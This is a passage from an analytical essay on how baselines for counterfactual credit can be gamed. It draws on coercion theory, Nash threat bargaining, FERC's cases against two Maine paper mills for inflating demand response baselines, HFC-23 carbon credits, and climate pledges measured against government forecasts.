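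Philosophers face the same difficulty in distinguishing threats from offers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion points out that a robber and a pharmaceutical company could both propose "your money or your life". The robber's proposal is a threat because refusing it leaves the victim worse off than some baseline, while the company's is an offer because refusing it does not.

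Robert Nozick, whose 1969 essay began much of this debate, took the baseline to be the normal or expected course of events. Kiener, in the encyclopedia article *Coercion*, distinguishes two meanings of this, a statistical baseline (what usually happens) and a moral baseline (what morality requires). In Nozick's example, a slave owner who beats a man every morning proposes to spare him the next beating if he performs some task. The proposal is an offer relative to the statistical baseline but a threat relative to the moral one.

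The no-promise baseline is statistical, so it would credit the owner for each beating he promised to leave out. The more regular the beatings had been, the more credit he would earn.

Nozick's answer was to use whichever of the two baselines the recipient prefers. Michael Gorr argued that the recipient's preferences should then decide in every case, but that rule is too broad. Customers would prefer free electricity, so cutting off those who don't pay their bills would look like coercion. A scorer who let promisees choose the baseline would have a similar problem, since a promisee who has to pay for credit would prefer a baseline under which they owe none.

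Alan Wertheimer uses the moral baseline, so a proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, often by violating their rights. A scorer who used this baseline would give the slave owner no credit for sparing a slave a beating, and the dangerous agent no credit for leaving other people's property alone.

A moral baseline would not settle how to credit the supplier. If the supplier never owed anyone an unpromised delivery, the promisee is entitled only to what the substitute brings. The moral baseline is then 4 and the credit is 6, whatever the supplier would have done without the promise. The supplier gains nothing by becoming less dependable, but a supplier that was certain to deliver anyway also earns 6 for a promise that changed nothing.

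Another drawback of the moral baseline is that it gives no credit to a violent agent that promises to stop and does, even though this may prevent a great deal of harm. People already in danger might want to reward such an agent, but if they are known to do so, other agents have a reason to become dangerous so that they can be rewarded for stopping. For a public score, the effect on other agents probably matters more, because everyone knows in advance what the score will reward.

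David Zimmerman imagines a destitute person on an island who accepts work for a pittance. The job improves their situation, but suppose the employer has also stopped anyone from building a boat. Zimmerman thinks the right baseline is the situation the worker would face without that interference. By this standard, a supplier that drove off its substitute would still have a baseline of 8.2 and earn 1.8. If the substitute had retired, the baseline would be 7 and the supplier would deserve the full 3, so the scorer needs to know why the substitute left.

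The encyclopedia entry suggests that trapping the worker is the coercive act in Zimmerman's case, and that the job offer itself may only be exploitative. A scorer could likewise leave the credit at 3 and penalise the supplier separately for what it did to the substitute.

### What a threat is worth in a negotiation

Game theorists have worked out how much an agent can gain from the power to do harm. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his earlier theory of bargaining to situations in which the two sides can make threats. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, explain the version in which the players can pay each other. Each player first declares what it will do if the talks fail. The two then cooperate to get the largest possible total, *s*, and split equally whatever they have gained compared with failure. (This *s* has nothing to do with the substitute.)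 If failure would give them π₁ and π₂, the first player ends up with

π₁ + ½[*s* − (π₁ + π₂)] = ½*s* + ½(π₁ − π₂).

Only the difference between π₁ and π₂ matters, so the first player can gain from a threat that hurts itself, as long as it hurts the other player more.

In Kohlberg and Neyman's example, the first player can behave normally or wreck everything. If it behaves normally, the second player can either take a payoff of 5 and leave the first player 1, or take 4 and leave the first player 2. The total is 6 either way. If the first player wrecks everything, both get 0.

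If the first player couldn't wreck, the best difference it could get would be 1 − 5 = −4, so the formula would give it 3 − 2 = 1. Because it can wreck, it can hold the difference at 0 and receives 3, which is 2 more, even though neither player wants it to use that option.

A threat is worth less when carrying it out would hurt the player making it more. If wrecking could leave the first player with −1 and the other with 0, the first player's share falls from 3 to 2.5. Shapley's original way of applying his value to such games gives the first player 3.5 in both versions, because it calculates what each side could guarantee if the other did its worst, without counting how much the other would lose by doing so.

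Kalai and Kalai report in *Cooperation in Two Person Games Revisited* that all the major solutions of this type agree for two players who can pay each other. The result is therefore not specific to Nash's method.

Kohlberg and Neyman use a generalisation to estimate how much officials could extract in bribes. A regulator that can approve or block the projects of many firms, but produces nothing, is worth about a quarter of the firms' total output. If either of two regulators can give approval, they are worth only about a twelfth together, or a twenty-fourth each. So one regulator could increase its value sixfold by getting rid of the other, much as the supplier gains by removing its substitute.

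Diffractor's forum post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* objects that a rule like this rewards people for inventing new ways to hurt each other. If someone gains an option that costs them nothing and that the other side would pay $1,000 to avoid, the formula entitles them to $500. Counterfactual credit with a no-promise baseline would credit them with the whole $1,000 if the scorer believed that they would otherwise have used the option.

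Threats to wreck everything may not be credible, since carrying them out often hurts the threatener too. Diffractor suggests basing the split on a fallback in which each side does what is best for itself, given what the other does. In Kohlberg and Neyman's example, wrecking everything is never the first player's best move, so the fallback gives the players 1 and 5, and the first player gains nothing by making the threat.

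A commenter replied that agents would then have a reason to change their own preferences before bargaining. An agent that had come to enjoy destruction would have a credible fallback. It would resemble the supplier that has really stopped making unpromised deliveries, whose baseline is low even when measured accurately.

### When it pays to spoil one's record

A scorer who doubts a supplier's claim about its default can look at the supplier's past performance. This makes lying less useful, but it gives the supplier a reason to perform badly while the scorer is collecting the record.

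Suppose the baseline is the supplier's average output over *n* past rounds, and the supplier loses *c* for each unit it cuts. If it cuts its output by *x* in one of those rounds, it loses *cx*, and every baseline that includes that round falls by *x*/*n*. Let *w* be the value of a unit of credit to the supplier.

Consider first a supplier that the scorer assesses in every round, always against the previous *n* rounds. Cutting output by *x* loses it *x* in credit straight away. It then gains *x*/*n* in each of the next *n* rounds, after which the bad round drops out of the window. The change in total credit is

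−*x* + *n* × (*x*/*n*) = 0.

The later gains only cancel the loss, and the supplier is still out of pocket by *cx*. Cutting doesn't pay.

This protection can fail in two cases. If credit cannot go below zero and the supplier was going to earn none in that round, it loses nothing by doing worse. It can also gain by doing worse now if credit will be worth more later, for instance because a large customer is about to choose a supplier. If a unit of credit is worth *w*₀ now and *w*₁ later, the supplier gains by cutting when *w*₁ − *w*₀ is more than *c*.

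Now suppose the scorer uses *n* unscored rounds to set a baseline and then freezes it for *T* scored rounds. The cut loses no credit when the supplier makes it, and it adds *x*/*n* to the credit in each of the *T* later rounds. The gain is worth *wTx*/*n*, so cutting pays when

*wT*/*n* > *c*.

With *n* = 5, *T* = 25, *w* = 0.3 and *c* = 1, the left side is 0.3 × 25/5 = 1.5, so each unit of lost output costs the supplier 1 and brings in 1.5. Because the gain and the cost both rise in proportion to the cut, the supplier should cut as much as it can in all five rounds.

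In the delivery example, withholding one delivery lowers what the promisee gets from 10 to the substitute's 4, so *x* is 6. The supplier loses 6 and gains 30 in credit, worth 9, for a net gain of 3. The promisee loses 6, but this happens in the rounds before scoring begins, when nobody is giving or taking away credit.

With the other numbers unchanged, the supplier stops gaining if the scorer uses the baseline for 16 rounds or fewer, or sets it from 8 rounds or more. The supplier can still lower the whole baseline when it is set from more rounds, but it loses more by doing so because it has to spoil more rounds.

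### The same calculation for electricity customers

Many demand response programmes combine these arrangements. The window rolls forward but includes only ordinary days, and the company pays for reductions only on event days, when it has asked for them. A customer can therefore raise its baseline figure on days when it earns no credit. Wang and Tang prove that a customer maximising its expected payoff will use at least as much as normal on ordinary days and no more than normal on event days.

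*Incentives to Manipulate Demand Response Baselines With Uncertain Event Schedules* (Ellman and Xiao, 2021) derives almost the same condition as the one above. If the baseline is the customer's average consumption over the last *n* ordinary days, and the customer pays a penalty for exceeding it on event days, one extra unit of consumption on an ordinary day earns the customer *wM*/*n*, where *w* is the payment per unit of reduction and *M* is the expected number of event days whose baselines will include that day. *M* replaces *T* because the customer doesn't know when events will come.

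If each day has the same chance *e* of being an event day and the season is long, *M* has a simple form. The ordinary day stays in the window until *n* more ordinary days have passed, and the expected number of events in that time is *ne*/(1 − *e*). The *n* cancels, so inflating the figure pays when

*we*/(1 − *e*) > *c*.

A longer window gives each day less weight but keeps it in the baseline for longer. With a *w* of 0.3 and a *c* of 1, the supplier would gain from spoiling the record only if more than about 77% of rounds were scored. Manipulation was so profitable in the earlier example because the baseline was frozen.

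Electricity customers can have much lower costs. Ellman and Xiao base their simulations on a New York programme that pays $3 for each kilowatt-hour of reduction, with about three events expected in a 150-day season. That makes *e* 0.02, so an extra kilowatt-hour used on an ordinary day brings in about 6 cents. Charging a battery is profitable because it wastes only about 2 cents of electricity per kilowatt-hour, but running appliances for no reason costs 20 cents and loses money.

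*Customer Incentives for Gaming Demand Response Baselines*, an earlier version of the work, compares simulated customers who can and cannot inflate their consumption. When the baseline is average consumption over the last five ordinary days, a customer who can inflate it spends about $2.90 more over the season and collects $9 more in payments. The real reduction is 6 kilowatt-hours in both cases, but inflation raises the measured reduction from 6 to 9, so the company pays $4.50 for each kilowatt-hour it really saves.

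Knowing when events are likely makes more expensive methods worthwhile. Ellman and Xiao also simulate a season with two consecutive days that each have a 50% chance of an event. Electricity use on a day just before them counts toward the baseline for about one event on average. If that day has a weight of one fifth in the baseline, using an extra kilowatt-hour then earns roughly 60 cents, enough to justify running the appliances. A promiser that can predict when people will ask for its promises has the same advantage.

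Costs in Wang and Tang's model rise smoothly, so customers can choose how much to manipulate the baseline. At its normal level of consumption, a customer values one more unit at about its price, so a small increase has almost no net cost. The customer therefore gains from some manipulation whenever it expects an extra unit to raise later payments. It keeps increasing its consumption until the net cost of the next unit equals the later payments it expects from that unit.

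They simulated this with data from one household, adding random variation. Manipulation increased as the payment rose from 6 to 12 to 18 cents per kilowatt-hour. When the baseline averaged every day in the window, lengthening the window from three days to seven made little difference, which is consistent with *n* cancelling out. At 6 cents and a seven-day average there was almost no manipulation. This may be partly because the simulated household could choose among only ten levels of consumption, which ruled out very small increases.

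Some programmes adjust the baseline on the day of the event to make it more accurate, but this also gives customers a quicker way to manipulate it. *Mechanism Design for Demand Response Programs* (Muthirayan et al., 2017) describes the California grid operator's method, which compares a customer's consumption shortly before an event with its consumption at the same time on earlier days. The method then scales the baseline up or down by that ratio, within a limit of 20%. In the paper's example, extra consumption before the event costs 0.15 per unit and brings in at least 0.30, so each customer raises its consumption by the full 20%. This is like a window of one round followed by one scored round, so the condition reduces to *w* > *c*.

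A battery that schedules itself removes most of the effort or discomfort that manipulation used to take. *Model Predictive Control-Based Battery Scheduling and Incentives to Manipulate Demand Response Baselines* (Ellman and Xiao, 2019) simulates a customer with such a battery and finds that inflated consumption on ordinary days could account for more than 66% of the average measured reduction. The software only has to look for the schedule with the highest payoff, so the customer may never know that it is manipulating the baseline.

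## Evidence from electricity, waste gas and national climate pledges

According to US regulators, two paper mills in Maine drew extra power from the grid in 2007 while the grid operator was setting their baselines, then collected payments for returning to normal use. The simulated electricity customers in these models do the same. Investigators obtained meter readings, company documents and sworn testimony, so the mills' motive is clearer than in most disputes about baselines.

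### Five days at a paper mill

The grid operator, ISO New England, paid large customers to draw less power on weekdays between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. A new customer's baseline was its average draw in those hours over its first five business days. The operator then updated the baseline with each new day's use, but left out any day on which it had accepted the customer's offer to cut back. Counting those days would understate the customer's normal use, according to the enforcement staff report in the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC)'s *Order to Show Cause and Notice of Proposed Penalty* (2012).

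This exception let customers keep their first baselines more or less indefinitely by offering every weekday to cut back at the lowest price allowed, $50 per megawatt-hour. The market price was nearly always higher, so the operator nearly always accepted.

The mill in Rumford used about 95 megawatts and made nearly all of it with its own generator. In mid-2007 a consultant, Richard Silkman of Competitive Energy Services (CES), suggested that it join the programme. Under his plan, the mill would turn its generator down during the five baseline days and buy the missing power from the grid.

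Meter readings show that just before 7 a.m. on each of the five days, the mill's draw from the grid jumped to between 30 and 45 megawatts, and just after 6 p.m. it dropped to between 5 and 10. FERC's staff concluded that the mill had cut its own generation by 30 to 40 megawatts. The mill then ran its generator as usual for six months, while offering a reduction at the lowest price on almost every working day.

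On the first day, the operator paid $36,193 for a reduction that the staff say never happened. By early February 2008 it had paid $3.34 million. Rumford got 85% of this and CES got 5%. The other 10% went to Constellation, the company that had enrolled Rumford in the programme.

The mill had expected to spend an extra $120,000 on power during the baseline days. If payments continued at the first day's rate, its share would cover that expense in four days. Five days of measurement set the baseline for roughly 130 working days of payments, so the mill met the earlier condition for profiting from a distorted baseline by a wide margin.

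Some of Rumford's managers were suspicious. Its utilities superintendent testified that "anytime you hear something that sounds too good to be true, you question it." They raised their doubts with CES, which assured them the plan was proper, but nobody asked Constellation or the grid operator. Silkman told investigators that customers commonly understood some of the operator's programmes to pay them for doing nothing. The staff found no document from the time that mentioned turning the generator down for the baseline, although both companies agreed that this was the plan.

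### What would the mill have done otherwise?

Rumford did not dispute the main facts. It first argued that the five days showed its real default, because it would have cut the generator's output even without the programme. An economist it hired calculated that producing more than 60 megawatts cost more than buying the power. If so, the mill generated more because of the programme and had earned its payments.

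FERC's staff responded by citing the mill's instructions to its operators. In May 2007, two months before the baseline days, the mill had told them to turn the generator down and buy power only when the grid price was below $40 per megawatt-hour. Generating power cost the mill about $45, according to company documents. The economist's revised estimates ranged from $66 to $115, but she had not asked the mill's staff what they intended, and the mill had declined to give her its production costs.

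The instructions are good evidence because the mill wrote them to save money on power, before anyone argued about its baseline. The superintendent also testified that, without the programme, he would have expected the generator to run at its normal output.

Rumford later argued that every megawatt-hour it generated was one the grid did not have to supply. By that reasoning, it could have turned the generator off completely during the baseline days and claimed credit for everything it produced afterwards. The staff pointed out that the new argument was hard to reconcile with the first, since the mill could not have been planning both to cut its generation and to carry on as before.

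The later argument is about which baseline to use. If the promised act is running the generator, the no-act baseline is a mill with its generator off, drawing about 95 megawatts. The mill would earn credit against that baseline for nearly all the power it generates, even though it had always generated that power. FERC's rules define demand response as a reduction from *expected* consumption, which is much closer to a no-promise baseline. The mill would earn no credit against a no-promise baseline because it would have run the generator anyway.

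Rumford also complained that the rules did not tell customers how to run their equipment while the operator was setting the baseline. The staff agreed that the rules did not explicitly forbid what Rumford had done, but replied that no rules can list every kind of fraud in advance.

### How the cases ended

Rumford settled in March 2013. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), the mill admitted that it had turned its generator down during the baseline days and that no accepted offer had ever led it to reduce its consumption. It neither admitted nor denied FERC's claim that this was fraud.

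The second mill, Lincoln Paper and Tissue, was smaller. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) found that Lincoln turned its generator down by about 3 megawatts in the measured hours of its five baseline days, which raised the mill's draw from the grid from about 16 megawatts to 19. The replacement power cost about $10,000. Lincoln confirmed with Constellation that accepted offers would freeze its baseline and made offers on nearly every working day until February 2008. The operator paid $445,901, of which Lincoln received $379,016.

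The operator turned down Lincoln's offers on seven days, five of them because Lincoln had missed the deadline. Lincoln's mostly frozen baseline changed nine times and ended 1.66 megawatts lower, which removed more than half of the original inflation. If the baseline had kept updating, the scheme would probably have ended within weeks.

Lincoln denied that it had meant to mislead anyone and refused to pay. FERC sued, and the mill filed for bankruptcy in 2015. In FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016), the mill admitted the facts about its generator but, like Rumford, neither admitted nor denied fraud.

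FERC also penalized the consultants. Its *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) fined CES $7.5 million and required the firm to give up its $166,841 in fees, and a separate order fined Silkman $1.25 million personally. A spokesman told the Press Herald that CES and Silkman had not had a fair hearing or a chance to cross-examine witnesses.

They never got that chance at a trial. In the main later ruling, *Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, Woodcock decided only that FERC had sued in time. The judge also noted that FERC's rules barred the two from attending any deposition in the investigation except Silkman's. In November 2020 they agreed to pay $1.475 million over seven years, again without admitting or denying the violations (Energy Bar Association, 2021). FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions 2020* divides this into penalties of $708,159 for CES and $600,000 for Silkman, plus the return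 of the fees.

| | Received from the programme | Penalty FERC set | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumford | $2.84 million | $10 million, plus repayment | Paid $3.04 million because of bankruptcy |
| Lincoln | $0.38 million | $5 million, plus repayment | FERC became a creditor for both sums in the bankruptcy |
| CES and Silkman | $0.17 million | $8.75 million, plus repayment | Agreed to pay $1.475 million |

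FERC expected Lincoln to be unable to pay in full. The repayment ranked ahead of the penalty, but it was an unsecured claim, and the Bangor Daily News (2016) noted that creditors usually recover only part of such claims.

Rumford paid only $200,000 more than it had received. Before legal fees and any damage to its reputation, another mill that expected the same costs, payments and settlement would gain by copying Rumford unless the chance of getting caught was above about 89%. If Rumford had paid the full $10 million penalty as well as the repayment, that figure would be about 21%. Penalties are therefore a weak deterrent for a firm close to bankruptcy.

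A rule change worked much faster than the penalties. In February 2008 the grid operator tied the lowest permitted offer to fuel prices, which raised it from $50 to $121. The operator would then accept low offers less often, so baselines would start updating again. Both mills stopped collecting payments that month, nearly 13 years before the last of the cases ended.

### Households in Anaheim

In *Residential Customer Response to Real-time Pricing*, the economist Frank Wolak studies ordinary customers rather than mills. He analyses an experiment with 123 households in Anaheim, California, in the summer and early autumn of 2005. Households in the treatment group could earn a rebate by using less electricity than a reference level during peak hours on certain critical days.

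On critical days, the treatment group used 12% less electricity in the peak hours than the control group. But Wolak finds that much of the estimated reduction came from the treatment group using more than the control group on days that were not critical. The rebates covered almost seven times as much electricity as he estimates households saved on critical days, so about 85% of the reductions that earned a rebate were not real.

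Wang and Tang's model predicts that customers who want a better baseline will use more power on ordinary days. The households did use more on those days, but this doesn't prove they were trying to get a better baseline. They may have moved some of their laundry or cooling to days when using power did not cost them a rebate. Wolak found no significant difference between the groups on the day before or after a critical day, which is evidence against a shift to neighbouring days, though a sample this small could miss a modest one.

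The gap between the rebates and the real savings is even weaker evidence of manipulation. Wolak takes it as strong evidence that the method for setting the reference level was too generous. Such a method can produce a gap without any manipulation, because it pays households for not using electricity they were never going to use.

The Anaheim results are consistent with some households inflating their use, but they do not show that any household did so deliberately. The mills' extra electricity use is much harder to explain innocently, because it began and ended with the hours used to set the baseline.

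### Making more gas in order to destroy it

The mills changed their behaviour for five days, then went back to normal. A chemical plant that earns credit for destroying a waste gas has a reason to produce more of it for as long as the credit lasts.

HFC-23 is an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, a coolant that is also used to make some plastics. It is a greenhouse gas, and the Kyoto Protocol's carbon markets counted one tonne of it as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, plants in developing countries could earn credits by burning the gas instead of releasing it. Companies and governments in richer countries bought the credits and counted them towards their own targets.

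The baseline was the amount of waste gas a plant would have released if it had not burned any. This no-act baseline was usually accurate for any given tonne of waste, because plants did release the gas where no law prohibited it. But a plant can affect how much waste it makes by running the process differently.

Suppose a plant makes 10,000 tonnes of coolant a year. If its waste is 2% of that, it can burn 200 tonnes of HFC-23 and earn 2.34 million credits. If it lets the waste rise to 3%, it can burn 300 tonnes and earn 3.51 million. The extra 1.17 million credits come from gas it would not otherwise have made.

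If the plant burns all of the extra gas, none of it reaches the atmosphere. The damage comes from the extra credits, which allow their buyers to release another 1.17 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The supplier that stopped making unpromised deliveries instead did its damage in rounds without a promise. Burning the original 200 tonnes is still a real reduction if the plant would have released them, so only a third of the credits are false.

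The scheme's designers had foreseen some of this. They limited the waste that could earn credits to 3% of coolant production, or to the plant's own past rate if that was lower, and limited the amount of coolant that counted. A plant therefore could not increase its credits indefinitely. But it still had no reason to bring its waste below the limit, because doing so would earn it fewer credits.

In *Perverse Incentives under the CDM* (2011), Lambert Schneider used monitoring data to show that the plants made less HFC-23 in periods when destroying it earned no credits, for instance after a plant had used up its yearly allowance of coolant production. This is fairly strong evidence because it compares each plant with itself, so differences in age or design between plants cannot explain the result. Some other change in the process could explain it, but that change would have had to happen in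 step with the credits.

Russian plants took part in a related scheme called Joint Implementation. Schneider and Anja Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia*, studied every project there that destroyed HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride, another very powerful greenhouse gas. In all of them, the plants produced more waste gas than ever before once they could earn credits by doing so.

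The Russian data include no control group of similar plants without credits, but they support Schneider's earlier finding. Waste gas fell when credits stopped in one scheme and rose when they became available in the other. Together, the two findings make it very likely that the credits caused at least some of the extra gas.

An operator might have raised the waste deliberately, or might have stopped spending money to keep it down once it became valuable. The false credits are the same in both cases, so neither study needs to show the managers' motives. Motive would matter for a fine, but to correct the credits, a scorer only needs to know how much waste the plant would have made if it couldn't earn them. With a fixed benchmark for waste per tonne of coolant, the scorer wouldn't have to estimate even that for each plant.

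### Pledges measured against a government's own forecast

Under the Paris Agreement, each country writes its own climate pledge. Some countries promise to reduce emissions below a past level. Others promise a percentage cut from "business as usual", a forecast, usually written by the same government, of what their emissions would be without new policies.

If the forecast is *B* and the promised cut is a fraction *r* of it, the country may emit (1 − *r*)*B*. By raising the forecast, the government can emit more while promising the same percentage cut, or announce a larger percentage cut while keeping the same target in tonnes.

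South Korea's pledges show how much the choice of baseline affects the headline percentage. In 2015 it promised to emit 37% less in 2030 than its forecast of 850.6 million tonnes, which comes to about 536 million. In 2020 it restated the pledge as a cut of 24.4% from its 2017 emissions of 709.1 million tonnes, which also comes to about 536 million. The percentage fell by a third, but the promised level of emissions stayed the same. Neither version was dishonest, and the later one was easier to check.

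Mexico loosened its climate pledge by raising the forecast it was measured against. In 2015 it promised to emit 22% less in 2030 than a forecast of 973 million tonnes, which allowed it about 759 million. Its 2020 update kept the 22% but raised the forecast to 991 million, which allowed it 14 million tonnes more. Greenpeace Mexico challenged the update, and a court suspended it in 2021.

A government can have an honest reason to raise a forecast, such as better data on past emissions. In 2022 Mexico increased its promised cut to 35%, which with the higher forecast allows emissions of about 644 million tonnes, well below the original target. This reduced permitted emissions by much more than the 2020 revision had raised them, which makes it harder to take that revision as proof of a plan to emit more.

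Turkey's forecast was much further from what happened. In its 2015 pledge, Turkey forecast that its emissions would reach 1,175 million tonnes in 2030 without new policies, and promised to keep them to 929 million, a cut of 21%. Its emissions in 2022 were only about 560 million tonnes, so it could have increased them by almost two-thirds by 2030 and kept its promise. In 2023 it raised the promised cut to 41% from the same forecast, which still left room for emissions to grow.

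These figures show that the pledge asked for little, much as Downs and colleagues suspected of treaties in general. They do not show that Turkey inflated its forecast on purpose. Write *B* for the government's forecast, *B*\* for what emissions would really have been without new policies, and *E* for actual emissions. The apparent cut is then

*B* − *E* = (*B* − *B*\*) + (*B*\* − *E*).

The first bracket is the error in the forecast, and the second is what the policies achieved. Observers can see *B* and *E*, but not *B*\*. If a country forecasts 1,000 and emits 800, it may have cut emissions by 200. If *B*\*, the true figure without new policies, was 850, it cut them by 50 and the other 150 was forecast error. If *B*\* was 780, its policies raised emissions by 20.

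Even someone who knew *B*\* would have to work out how much of the first bracket is honest error and how much is deliberate inflation. Forecasters in a fast-growing country may reasonably expect growth to continue, and then a recession or a fall in the price of solar panels leaves emissions below their forecast. Governments also tend to be optimistic about growth when they write budgets, and the same optimism raises their emissions forecasts without anyone thinking about the climate pledge.

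Comparing forecasts across many countries can help. If the errors were honest and independent, some forecasts should turn out too low. If nearly all were too high, that would be grounds for suspicion but not proof. The pandemic reduced emissions almost everywhere in 2020, so forecasts from 2015 could all miss in the same direction. Countries that expect rapid growth are also more likely to choose this kind of pledge, and their growth forecasts can be further off.

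A more useful comparison would be with forecasts that have no bearing on the pledge. If a government's climate pledge assumed annual growth of 6% while its energy ministry was planning power stations for 4%, it would be harder to explain the higher figure as an honest error. Outside projections, such as Jesús Crespo Cuaresma and Lukas Vashold's emissions projections for 173 countries, can serve a similar purpose. Outsiders may know less about a country's plans than its government does, but they do not get credit for its cuts. A government could still forecast higher emissions than they do without acting in bad faith, because outsiders can be wrong too.

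A country has a stronger incentive to inflate its baseline when it can sell its reductions. Article 6 of the Paris Agreement allows such sales, and requires the seller to add the tonnes it sells back to its own emissions when it reports on its pledge. This stops two countries from counting the same reduction, but it protects the climate only if the seller's pledge is demanding. A country that has promised to emit at most 800 million tonnes, and would emit 700 million without any effort to cut emissions, can sell 100 million tonnes of reductions and still keep its promise. The buyer then emits more, although the seller has made no cuts to offset the increase.

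### Three routes to a lower baseline

These cases differ in how the promiser could raise the baseline and in what outsiders can find out afterwards.

| Route | Case | What changes | Evidence that credit affected it | Evidence of intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted record | Paper mills | Power drawn from the grid on five days | Very strong | Strong: timing, testimony and admitted facts |
| Distorted record, possibly | Anaheim households | Use on ordinary days | Moderate | None |
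| Worsened default | HFC-23 plants | Waste gas actually produced | Strong | Indirect: waste rose and fell with the credits |
| Misreported forecast | National pledges | A number in a document | Weak | Weak without internal documents |

Distorting the record leaves the most evidence, because the promiser has to do something unusual at a particular time and then stop. At both mills, the extra power draw matched the measured hours almost exactly. A more careful mill could have turned its generator down in the evenings too, which would have looked more like a real change in operations but cost more.

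A worsened default is harder to recognise at a single plant, because the extra waste is real and continues for as long as the credits do. An inspector would find that the plant made and burned exactly as much gas as it reported. Schneider could detect the effect because the credits sometimes stopped. If they had been available continuously from a plant's first day, there would have been no period without credits for comparison.

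A government can misreport a forecast without changing its behaviour. Rumford expected to pay $120,000 to raise its baseline, while a government can add millions of tonnes to its forecast by assuming slightly faster growth. If the country then changes its policies, the future it forecast will not occur, so later measurements cannot show whether the forecast was right.

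## Whether the baseline can be measured without trusting the promiser

Nobody can check what a country's emissions would have been without its climate policies, because the country has only one history. Promises between suppliers and customers are smaller and more frequent, so a scorer can stop some of them from taking effect and watch what happens. Defenders of counterfactual credit say this lets the scorer observe the baseline without asking the promiser for it. Critics reply that the promiser still shapes what the scorer observes. The defenders have a good case about other people's behavior, but the critics are right about the promiser's own default.

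### Refusing promises at random

Suppose the supplier offers to promise a delivery, and the promisee turns down one offer in ten at random. After a refusal, the supplier is free to deliver or not. In the earlier example, the promisee would get 8.2 on average in the refused rounds. That gives the credit of 1.8 without asking the supplier about its plans.

The refusal has to come after the offer. Without random refusals, a supplier could collect credit by promising only the deliveries it was certain to make, because the scorer used one average for certain and doubtful deliveries alike. If some of those promises were refused at random, the refused deliveries would all arrive anyway, so the supplier's measured credit would be 0.

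The estimate is noisy, though, because a refused round brings either 10 or 4. After 30 refusals, the average still has a standard error of about 0.5, and promisees have lost 30 × 1.8 = 54 in value.

A worse problem is that the supplier knows when someone has refused its promise. If the promisee refuses a fraction *f* of offers, each refused round helps set the baseline for (1 − *f*)/*f* accepted ones. Withholding deliveries from refused promisees therefore pays when

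*w*(1 − *f*)/*f* > *c*,

where *w* is again the value of a unit of credit to the supplier and *c* is what it loses for each unit it withholds. This is the earlier condition for spoiling one's record, with accepted promises in place of event days. If *w* is 0.3, *c* is 1 and the promisee refuses one offer in ten, the left side is 2.7, so the supplier should withhold. The promisee would have to refuse more than 23% of offers to make this unprofitable.

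A refused promise may also differ from no promise at all, since the supplier has already offered it. Ismayilov and Potters (2012), in *Promises as Commitments*, ran a trust game, in which one player decides whether to trust a second, who can honour or exploit that trust. The second player could first write the other a message, but each message had a 50% chance of being replaced by a blank sheet. Players who promised to cooperate were more likely to do so than players who didn't, even when the message never arrived. This looked like evidence that a promise binds the person who makes it even if nobody hears it.

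In a later version, *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?*, Ismayilov and Potters added a group that could send messages but not promises. Average cooperation did not fall. They concluded that cooperative people had simply been more likely to promise. The supplier that promises deliveries it is certain to make is similar, although the players in this experiment were not trying to beat a baseline.

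In *Trust and Promises over Time*, Ederer and Schneider found that communication, mostly through promises, raised cooperation by about 50% compared with a group that could not communicate at all. Both results could be right if talking makes people more cooperative and promising adds little to it. In that case, a scorer who blocked all contact in the refused rounds would credit promises with the effect of conversation.

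### Twenty-three event days in Sacramento

The scorer also has to choose whether to randomise promises or promisers. Randomising promises lets the scorer compare the same supplier with and without a promise. An electricity study suggests that such comparisons can be badly wrong even when nobody is trying to manipulate them.

*Spillover as a cause of bias in baseline evaluation methods* (Todd, Cappers and colleagues, 2019) checks a standard way of setting baselines against a randomised trial by Sacramento's electricity utility. On 23 event days over two summers, households on the trial tariff paid 75 cents per kilowatt-hour between 4 and 7 p.m., several times the usual price. The utility enrolled some households automatically and let them opt out, while others had to sign up. A randomly chosen control group stayed on the ordinary tariff, so the trial gave an unbiased estimate of the average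 saving.

The standard method takes a household's last five ordinary weekdays before the event, drops the day with the lowest use, and averages peak-hour use over the other four. To adjust for the weather, it then adds the difference between the household's use earlier on the event day and its average use in the same hours on those four days. Previous comparisons ranked this among the best methods in common use.

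It detected only 39% of the true savings in the group enrolled automatically and 46% among those who signed up. It underestimated the savings on 21 of the 23 days in the first group and 22 in the second.

Much of the error came from *spillover*, meaning that households also cut their consumption outside the hours when the price was high. Suppose a household would have used 4 units in the peak hours without the programme. With the programme, it resets its thermostat and uses 3.5 units in those hours on ordinary days and 3 on event days. It saves 1 unit on an event day, but comparing that day with its ordinary days shows a saving of only 0.5.

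Todd and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to reprogram a thermostat once, may form new habits, or may worry about missing an alert. They estimate that spillover explains 0.12 of the 0.21 kilowatt-hours per hour that the method missed in the first group, and 0.26 of the 0.33 that it missed in the second. They did not identify the cause of the rest.

This was not gaming, because these households paid for what they used and had no baseline to beat. For the same reason, the error did not hurt them. But a supplier whose credit depended on such a comparison would lose credit because of the error if making promises taught it to be more dependable in general. If its chance of delivering without a promise rose from 0.7 to 0.85, its credit for each kept promise would fall from 1.8 to 0.9, although its promisees would be better off.

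A control group of suppliers that make no promises avoids this problem. It is also hard to manipulate, because suppliers who earn credit can't affect the baseline, and the control suppliers have no credit to gain by changing it. But it gives only an average, and Todd and colleagues point out that their trial cannot provide an unbiased estimate for any single household. With an average baseline, a supplier that was certain to deliver anyway would again earn credit for being more dependable than the others.

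Evaluators can also use records from before the programme began, when nobody had a reason to distort them. FERC's staff used such evidence when they cited instructions the Rumford mill had written two months before its baseline days. Todd and colleagues tried a method that matched each event day to an earlier day with similar weather. It reduced the average error from 0.21 to 0.09 in one group and from 0.33 to 0.10 in the other, although its difference from the standard method was not statistically significant. Old records also become less relevant as households or suppliers change.

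### Running the agents again

A scorer can rerun software agents with one thing changed. This lets the scorer examine a particular promise instead of an average over many, and nobody has to go without a delivery.

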